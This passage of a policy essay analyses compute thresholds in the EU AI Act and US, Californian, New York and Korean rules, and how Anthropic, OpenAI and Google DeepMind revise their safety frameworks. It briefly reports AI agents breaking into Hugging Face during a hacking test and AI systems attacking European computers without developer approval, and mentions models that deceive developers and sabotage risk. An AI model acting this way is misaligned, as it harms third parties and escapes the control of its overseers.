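By late November 2026 the Commission had apparently announced no change to the threshold. The AI Board met on 18 November, and the meeting summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers subjects from autonomous vehicles to AI literacy but does not mention amending the threshold. The board expects to meet again in early March 2027.

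The Commission also does not seem to have designated any model because of its capabilities rather than its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Act service desk advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. But the February list put off further rules on the criteria, so developers of models below the threshold have little guidance on when their models might be designated.

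Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission doesn't seem to have published one yet. Without a list, outsiders can't check how many models the threshold covers or whether the Commission's figures match independent estimates.

Several civil-society groups pointed to a related weakness in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes. The heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, so the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Better verification would help at any threshold and give the Commission better evidence for choosing a new one.

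### The Digital Omnibus

The EU completed a full legislative amendment of the AI Act while the compute threshold stayed the same. The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament later adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Talks with the member states then broke down over machinery and medical devices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that negotiators had set no date to resume.

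They nevertheless reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it became law on 8 July, 33 weeks after the proposal.

A delegated act could have been faster. If the Commission had adopted one by the end of 2025, it could have applied by the end of June 2026, even if Parliament or the Council had extended the objection period to six months. Companies would have known the new threshold before enforcement began.

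The Omnibus negotiators faced a deadline because, without an agreement, the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026, before many national authorities were ready. This gave them a strong reason to compromise even when they disagreed about medical devices. Updating the compute threshold has no similar deadline, because an outdated threshold causes problems gradually, as each new model crosses it.

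The Omnibus mostly eased or postponed compliance, but members of the European Parliament also added a ban during the negotiations on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament and the Council justified the ban partly by the spread of these systems since the original Act. The EU can therefore respond to new technology with stricter rules in well under a year, at least when the harm is widely recognized and few companies will defend it.

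The Omnibus set a deadline of 2 August 2027 for a different delegated act, in which the Commission must identify where existing product-safety laws provide enough protection to limit the AI Act's requirements, according to the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council. Lawmakers could have set a similar deadline for reviewing the compute threshold. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from its simplification of EU digital rules. This prevented governments from trading the threshold against other demands, but it also meant that the Omnibus deadline did not speed up its review.

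In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus mostly postponed those requirements rather than removing them. The speed of the Omnibus is therefore better evidence that the EU can change deadlines quickly than that it can settle substantive disputes.

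### Why the Commission may have waited

The length of the formal procedure for changing the threshold can't explain why it stayed at 10^25 FLOP, because the EU completed a longer procedure in the meantime. Simple regulatory capture is also a poor explanation, because France, Germany and parts of industry all asked for a change that would have eased the burden on companies, and the Commission had the power to start it. The largest developers, whose models would still have been covered, may not have pressed hard for the change.

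There are three more innocent explanations: legal predictability, a shortage of staff, and doubt about the right number.

Companies prepared for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and changing it shortly before August 2025 or August 2026 would have disrupted their plans. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as an early test of whether the Act can adapt and still be predictable. But predictability is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold at short notice than against raising it, because raising it gives companies less to do. Some companies would have wasted money on preparations if the threshold had been raised, but they waste more the longer the change is delayed.

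Staff shortages are a more convincing explanation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Two months later, the AI safety unit had about 40 people, and budget and staffing problems had hampered enforcement, according to a *New York Times* article summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

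The AI Office's staff had urgent work to do. On 29 August 2026 the office sent its first binding requests for information, including requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. The office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* that in June 2025 the Commission also postponed its first review of the Act's prohibited and high-risk uses because the rules for general-purpose models were more urgent. The Commission expected that review to describe trends, not propose major changes, so the delay is hard to attribute to companies protecting a favorable rule.

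A shortage of staff can keep an office from raising the threshold, but it is also a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or 1.4 to 3.3 models for each of the 36 people. At 10^26 FLOP, they forecast 12 to 38 models, or about one per person at most. Developers often have several models, which share much of the paperwork, but the higher threshold would still leave more time for each one.

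The third explanation is that officials could reasonably have asked whether to replace compute with a better measure before choosing another compute threshold. The October 2025 study was one of six that the Commission's research service published that week. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the others covered subjects such as safety benchmarks and whether a model's reach should count toward systemic risk.

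The events of 2026 gave them more reason for doubt. The open letter to EU leaders argued that the newest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems had attacked European computers without their developers' approval. Raising the threshold after such incidents would have looked like weakening safety rules, even if the models it exempted had nothing to do with the attacks. Parliament might also have objected. Axel Voss, a center-right German member, was already complaining that enforcement was inadequate.

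Under the fixed-cost model, if the right threshold grows five-fold a year, leaving the legal threshold unchanged for three years makes sense only if one revision costs as much as the harm from nearly nine years with a threshold that is off by a factor of ten. That cost seems far too high for a short delegated act that the Commission's own researchers had already studied. However, the model includes harm from the first day, and the EU threshold imposed no duties until August 2025, so the delay to be explained is closer to a year and a half than to three years.

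Staffing and doubt explain that delay better than procedure or simple regulatory capture does. But the Commission hasn't published its reasons, and fear of objections from Parliament would have led to the same inaction. Knowing whether officials drafted an amendment and dropped it, or never began one, would help.

### The American threshold of 10^26

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order directed the Commerce Department to replace this provisional threshold with its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

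The order also covered large computing clusters, defined as those with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and network connections of 100 gigabits per second, as Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40 percent of its peak. Harned warned that developers could train models across several sites so that no single data center reached the limit.

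In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The government therefore never revised the model threshold, even though it had unusually wide powers to do so.

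By then, a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, had already used the same number. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost threshold of $100 million. These figures matched an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that training at this scale would cost $70 million to $100 million. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation each year from 2027.

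Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also makes the threshold harder to change. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions, but any change requires a bill passed by both houses and signed by the governor.

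Annual advice does not guarantee that the threshold will be revised every year. If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed it that summer, an ordinary California law would take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, the largest training runs would have grown five-fold since the advice, assuming they kept growing at the recent rate. An urgent law can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority in each house.

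New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The presidential decree that accompanies South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses it. The government can amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so the Korean threshold is formally easier to change than those in California and New York.

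| Rule | Threshold | How the number can change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Delegated act, whenever the Commission finds it necessary | Commission; Parliament or the Council can object |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Commerce Department decision, with regular updates | No vote in Congress |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | New statute, after yearly advice from 2027 | Both houses and the governor |
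| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | New statute | Both houses and the governor |
| South Korea's decree | 10^26 | Amended decree | Government, without a vote in the National Assembly |

### What it costs to leave a shared number

A shared threshold makes compliance easier because a developer can work out once whether its model exceeds 10^26 FLOP and reuse much of its testing and documentation everywhere. But a shared threshold also reduces what any one government can achieve by changing only its own threshold.

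Suppose three jurisdictions use the same threshold, and a developer spends $5 million a year on testing a model for all three, plus $500,000 on separate filings in each. Its total cost is $6.5 million a year. If one jurisdiction raises its threshold and exempts the model, the developer saves only $500,000, because the other two still require the testing. If all three do the same, it saves $6.5 million, an average of about $2.2 million per revision.

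Revising alone therefore brings less than a quarter of the benefit of revising jointly, but takes the legislature just as much work. If unnecessary compliance is the only harm, the earlier model suggests waiting about 2.4 years between revisions instead of 1.45. Governments together revise too rarely, even though each may be acting sensibly.

A jurisdiction that lowers its threshold alone takes a different political risk. A company that no other jurisdiction covers would have to pay for testing because of that one government, could blame it for the expense, and might delay releasing its model there. If the tests found a dangerous ability and the company corrected it everywhere, other jurisdictions would benefit without having taken that risk. Each therefore has a reason to let another go first.

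American states also risk federal legal challenges to their AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and he complained that companies could face fifty different sets of rules. A state that adopts its own threshold makes this complaint more persuasive. Governor Hochul, by contrast, presented New York's law as building on California's.

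Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards when it prepares its advice, and align with a federal definition as far as that serves the purposes of the state law. Aligning thresholds reduces conflict between rules, but if other governments also wait for a common standard, an outdated number could remain in force everywhere.

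The disadvantages of acting alone can't explain the EU's delay. Its threshold is already a tenth of the other jurisdictions', so raising it to 10^26 FLOP would bring it into line with them. Coordination would become a problem at the next revision, which would move all of them away from a shared threshold.

Even identical thresholds may not cover the same models, because jurisdictions count computation differently. For this reason, the lobbying paper on the EU guidelines recommended that the Commission support international work on a common method. A common method would make the thresholds easier to compare, but no government could easily change it alone.

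A jurisdiction that copies a threshold also copies its weaknesses. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available language models by letting them build on one another's answers. The combination beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on a test of how well models follow instructions. Each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 operations, and Harned found it unclear how existing thresholds would treat the combination. If every jurisdiction counts only the compute of individual models, a system like this can fall below all of their thresholds.

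## How often AI companies revise their own safety frameworks

An AI company can change its safety framework, the published policy that sets which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, without a legislative vote. If procedure is what slows revision, these frameworks should change often. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

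### Twelve revisions

The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The last column is a judgment about whether each revision made the company's duties stricter, looser or clearer.

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main changes | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | First version | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; tests every six months instead of three; no fixed list of tests | Mixed |
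| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | New threshold for help with state weapons programs; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | No unconditional pledge to pause; regular risk reports | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | Clearer |
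| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | Trust can demand outside review of risk reports | Stricter |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Reworded threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; company must disclose redactions | Mixed |
| OpenAI Beta | 18 Dec 2023 | – | First version | – |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Persuasion dropped; more on misaligned models used inside the company | Mixed |
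| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Measures against models that deceive their developers | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | 230 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | 207 | Higher security standard against misuse | Stricter |

Google DeepMind's own list ended with version 3.1 in late July 2026. On 12 November, the only item newer than version 3.4 on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

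The median interval between revisions is 187 days, or about six months. But Anthropic made eight of the 12 revisions, at a median interval of about six weeks, and several changed only a few clauses. Counting only versions with a new whole number, the median is 392 days. By comparison, the EU compute threshold hasn't changed since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023.

In the earlier model, revising every 187 days makes sense if a revision costs about 4 percent as much as a year with a threshold that is off by a factor of ten. Revising every 392 days makes sense if a revision costs about 40 percent as much. The comparison is loose because most of these thresholds describe capabilities and don't become outdated at the rate that training runs grow. Still, it suggests that a small amendment costs a company very little, while a full rewrite is expensive even when no legislature is involved.

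Four of Anthropic's revisions came within 134 days of its 2026 rewrite. Some fixed problems in the new text, such as an ambiguity readers had pointed out. A steadily growing gap would not produce such a cluster.

### Changing the tests without changing the policy

A count of policy versions leaves out many changes to the tests. Anthropic's first policy specified some tests in advance. Version 2.0 instead required the company to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, using whatever tests it thought best at the time. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This made tests easier to update, but it also meant Anthropic could replace a stronger test with a weaker one without issuing a new version of the policy.

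Version 2.0 also relaxed some rules that Anthropic had just broken. The company admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, and the company said the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. It also disclosed that some tests had omitted basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, and that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the six-fold safety margin the policy called for. The new version dropped the fixed margin because Anthropic didn't think the science could support one.

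Those reasons are plausible, and Anthropic volunteered the failures. A company that missed a legal deadline, however, could not respond by moving it.

Anthropic now keeps some of its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can change without amending the policy, so anyone tracking only policy versions would miss those changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a goal it had completed, which was to develop an internal method that matched or beat its public bug bounties at finding ways around its safeguards.

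### Opposite decisions about manipulation

OpenAI's second version narrowed its framework to three kinds of capability, including biological and chemical ones. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that mass manipulation was no longer on the list. OpenAI said it removed this category because persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The newsletter thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the first version's highest threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. It also argued that OpenAI was still responsible even if society needed to respond too.

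Five months later, by contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Both companies were watching the same technology, so new evidence about models can't fully explain their decisions. They may have defined severe harm differently.

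*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that, in the same update, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. If several companies adopted such a clause, one such release could allow all of them to loosen their requirements. The clause is direct evidence that competition affects the content of a framework, although it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever made such an adjustment.

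*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compares the updated framework with the earlier version and finds the new one more sensibly structured and much better on misaligned models inside the company. But it argues that the new framework isn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't say how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Google DeepMind's revisions offer the least support for the incentive explanation. They came every seven to nine months, and all three added duties. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the latest revision an improvement, but criticized its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgment. A company gives up less by adding a threshold if it also decides whether that threshold has been crossed.

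### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 ended that requirement.

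Anthropic's main reason for revising its safety framework was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that specifying exact safeguards for future models was too rigid.

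The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow the recommendations for the most capable models, and delay development if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. This commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match the safety of competitors with comparable models if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained catastrophic risk.

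Neither condition is easy to meet. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, as reported in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The second condition requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including any that publish little. The collective action argument is a good reason to make a promise conditional, but every developer can use it. If each waits for the others, none will pause.

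Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, counted the abandoned commitment among the decisions that made him ask what the company stood for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes Amodei's reply, which listed sacrifices such as supporting California's SB 53 and delaying the model Mythos. thezvi agreed that these were large sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

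The timing of the rewrite is consistent with both the incentive explanation and a fixed cost of revision. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic said it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. According to the incentive explanation, companies should want to relax a rule when it is about to become burdensome. But a flawed rule also does little harm until a model comes close to triggering it, so a well-meaning author facing a fixed cost could have waited just as long.

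Anthropic narrowed its security standard in version 2.2 of its safety framework on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, rather than from a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but Anthropic was about to release a product and did not have to persuade any outside body.

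After dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay in an essay of 30 November 2026 and said that no safety incident had prompted it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the next. A company can therefore act cautiously without a binding rule, but it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

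### A threshold redefined as models approached it

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since the version 3.0 rewrite. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified capabilities, which is the harder test to meet because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.4 then excluded cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing.

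The policy gives an example of the first distinction. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve three-fold a year, the combined gain is nine-fold a year. Doubling that pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, which would otherwise take two years.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it was plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's unpublished data. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of the required 2. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold yearly gain instead of 81-fold, a difference too small to measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models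 hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July.

Both changes resolved an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach, shortly before Anthropic came close to it. That fits the incentive explanation. Anthropic's disclosure on 10 November fits it less well. The company told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A company determined to avoid the label could have waited for results from existing models. Zinner points out, though, that outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision.

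### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "critical", the highest level in its framework. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests.

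On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. Axios reported the announcement under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had published a new framework by December. If it hadn't, version 2 was then almost 20 months old, older than any version in the table had been when it was replaced.

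The August decisions don't appear in the table because they applied or supplemented the existing framework, but they probably affected OpenAI's work more than many of the numbered revisions affected Anthropic's. They also tightened OpenAI's policy at an inconvenient time, shortly before a major release. But self-interest can also lead a company to tighten its policy, since a company whose agents have attacked another business needs to reassure customers and governments. OpenAI may also have learned from the incident that its controls were inadequate, which would have led to the same pause.

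### How much three companies can show

Companies with an easy procedure for revising their frameworks made many small changes, which supports the fixed-cost explanation. The content of those changes, particularly OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's version 2.2, gives some support to the incentive explanation.

Three companies are a small sample. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with such policies, and these three may be unusual in how often they revise theirs or how much they disclose. All three were competing throughout the period, so their revisions can't be compared with any they made without competition. Outsiders also don't see the drafts a company rejected, and can't know whether it would have written a stricter framework without rivals.

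The companies also write the explanations for their own changes. Anthropic's list is unusually detailed, so readers can more easily find where it loosened its framework than where a competitor did. A comparison based on such lists would make more candid companies look worse.

### When the law enforces a company's own promises

California, New York and the EU all build on companies' own safety frameworks in their frontier AI rules. Requiring a company to follow its published framework allows the rules to be updated without a new statute each time. It also lets the company reduce its legal duties by editing the framework, and it discourages ambitious promises, since the company could be penalized for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out.

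Companies have begun to separate their legal compliance documents from their own safety policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond those requirements, remains separate. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from its policy. Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its policy and said the framework contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If only the compliance document is legally enforceable, a policy change as large as version 3.0 might not change Anthropic's legal duties.

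Legislators could set a minimum that no company may remove, or require notice before a framework changes. Five of the 12 revisions came less than 60 days after the previous version, so with a 60-day notice period new versions would have overlapped, as the American export levels did in 2001. Requiring notice only for looser rules would let companies tighten theirs immediately. But someone would have to decide which changes loosen the rules, and five of the 12 revisions in the table were mixed.

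## Thresholds that update automatically or on a schedule

A company can revise its own framework quickly because the people who want a change also control the procedure. Lawmakers can't easily do the same, but they can decide in advance how or when a threshold will change. Heim and Koessler distinguish fixed thresholds, which regulators have to update, from dynamic thresholds, which change according to a rule written into the law. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all chose fixed thresholds.

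### Indexing the number by formula

An indexed threshold changes by a formula, the way many pensions rise with consumer prices. If a law tripled a threshold of 10^25 FLOP every January, nobody would have to draft, negotiate or vote on the new number, and developers could calculate it years ahead. Lawmakers would still have to do the technical work, but most of it only once, when they chose the rate.

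The United States has indexed a similar threshold for two decades. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before a large merger. Congress set the basic threshold at $15 million in 1976 and did not change it until a 2000 law raised it to $50 million. That law also tied the threshold to gross national product starting in 2005. Yearly adjustments, which needed no vote, had raised it to $126.4 million by 2025. Most of these adjustments changed the threshold by less than 10 percent, and two lowered it slightly, whereas Congress's single revision had more than tripled it.

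AI regulators have no equivalent of the figure from a government statistical agency that merger regulators can rely on. The closest proposal Pistillo and colleagues discuss is to state the threshold in the effective compute of a particular year, as economists state prices in the dollars of one year. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency would then equal fewer ordinary FLOP as algorithms improved. But researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate effective compute, and the index wouldn't account for improvements in society's defenses.

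A threshold set in dollars is a kind of index, because the amount of compute it represents rises without any revision as compute gets cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy 2.7 times as much after three years, though the compute used in the largest training runs would grow much faster. New York's RAISE Act also had a $100 million minimum until amendments removed it in March 2026, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado).

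### A share of the largest training run

A relative threshold depends on the models developers have already trained, so the regulator doesn't have to forecast growth in training compute. Under the version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would identify the largest model so far every three months. For the next three months, the duties would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's training compute. If growth slowed, the threshold would rise more slowly too. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of new models above it would stay fairly stable.

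The weakness of relative thresholds is that a model can fall outside the rules because someone else trained a larger one. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon wouldn't become safer when a rival trained a larger model, unless defenders could use the larger one to stop the attack. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between relative and fixed thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. A single developer could also change every competitor's duties, because a training run ten times larger than any before it would raise the threshold tenfold and might exempt them all.

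### Three years under four rules

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used in the largest runs will grow fivefold each year. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would start at 10^25 FLOP, the same as the other three rules.

| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Rises 3x a year | 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
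| Falls 3x a year | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Five hypothetical models come out at the end of the third year. The table shows which rules cover them.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Fixed | Rising | Falling | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's largest model | 1.3 × 10^28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
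| Smaller rival's best model | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start-up's general model | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Small model distilled for hacking | 10^24 | No | No | Yes | No |
| University model | 2 × 10^23 | No | No | No | No |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, one operation in year three achieves as much as 27 operations did at the start. The start-up's model would then match a model trained with about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, which is 13 times the largest training run that existed when the law took effect. The rising and relative thresholds both exempt the start-up's model.

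The hacking model would match a starting model of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, even without extra benefit from distillation. All four rules would have covered that starting model on the first day, but by year three only the falling threshold covers the hacking model. A regulator who wants to study unprecedented abilities could accept this because the leading developer's model still gets tested, but one worried about the spread of hacking tools could not.

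### How a wrong index accumulates error

When a threshold is adjusted by a fixed rate each year, a small error in the rate compounds. Pistillo and colleagues report research suggesting that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. If that is right, a threshold that falls three-fold a year to track a fixed capability will be 1.7 times too low after three years and nearly six times too low after ten.

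Even an inaccurate index can be much better than none. Suppose the right threshold rises five-fold a year and the index raises the legal threshold only three-fold. After three years the legal threshold is 4.6 times too low, whereas a fixed one would be 125 times too low. In the earlier model, with a revision cost of 1, the index would lengthen the best interval between revisions from 1.45 years to 3.1 and cut the average yearly cost by just over half. Most routine updates would be automatic, and regulators would correct the index occasionally. Heim and Koessler likewise want regulators to be able to update a dynamic threshold.

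A threshold indexed in the wrong direction does more harm than a fixed one. If the right threshold falls three-fold a year and the legal one rises three-fold, the legal threshold is 729 times too high after three years, compared with 27 times for a fixed one. If harm grows as the square of the gap, measured in factors of ten, the wrongly indexed threshold does four times as much harm as the fixed one.

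An index can also rise too fast. If growth in training runs slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a threshold that rose five-fold a year would be eight times too high after three years, while a fixed one would be about 16 times too low. In the model, the five-fold index is better than a fixed threshold as long as the right threshold rises by more than about 2.2-fold a year. But the model treats setting the threshold too high and setting it too low as equally harmful, and a regulator who worries more about missing dangerous AI systems should choose a slower index.

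### A mandatory review with a deadline

A law can require the regulator to review a threshold by a certain date without requiring a change. This makes the review harder to neglect, but it doesn't remove the technical work or make a change easier to adopt. California's SB 53 provides only for yearly advice to the legislature. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change, which would be practical only if most checks were brief.

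Pistillo and colleagues cite the best general evidence, a survey of US federal agencies. Every agency said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time, and that they did so more often when the underlying science or technology was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as at least once every five years. The agencies were judging their own work, so they may have overstated the improvements.

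A clear interval doesn't guarantee a timely review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air-quality standards every five years. The agency set the standard for lead at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter of air in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, although six review deadlines had passed. It lowered the limit to 0.15 after an environmental group sued over the overdue review and a court set a date.

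Lead in the air had meanwhile fallen sharply as drivers stopped using leaded gasoline, so the old limit may have done less harm than the 30-year delay suggests. Even so, the case shows that enforcing a deadline may depend on someone willing and able to sue. A developer burdened by a low compute threshold would have a strong reason to sue over a late review, but members of the public might struggle to show that an overly high threshold had harmed them. Legislators could therefore give safety groups an explicit right to sue.

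Regulators can also meet a deadline with poor work, as the US government did in its six-monthly reviews of computer export levels.

### An expiry date

A threshold with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew or replace it. People who prefer the old number lose their usual advantage, since they also have to win a vote. If the duties lapse along with the threshold, developers who dislike them only have to block the renewal. If the law instead sets a very low fallback threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, developers have a reason to negotiate, but a deadlock would impose the duties on hundreds of models.

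The fallback therefore shifts bargaining power, much as an increasingly outdated policy does in Callander and Martin's model. An approaching deadline can make lawmakers act quickly, as it did with the Digital Omnibus, but they may postpone duties instead of improving them.

Governments can also keep rules in force after the law behind them expires. The law behind the US export controls on computers lapsed in August 2001, and Congress didn't replace it until August 2018. In the meantime, presidents maintained the controls under emergency powers, renewing the emergency every year. The expiry date didn't end the rules or force a timely debate. An expired compute threshold might actually stop applying, because a regulator may have no emergency powers to extend it.

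### An update that takes effect unless someone rejects it

Under the EU procedure for delegated acts, an amendment already takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, but the Commission has to propose it first. A stronger version would start automatically. A technical body would publish a new threshold every January, and it would apply from April unless someone rejected it.

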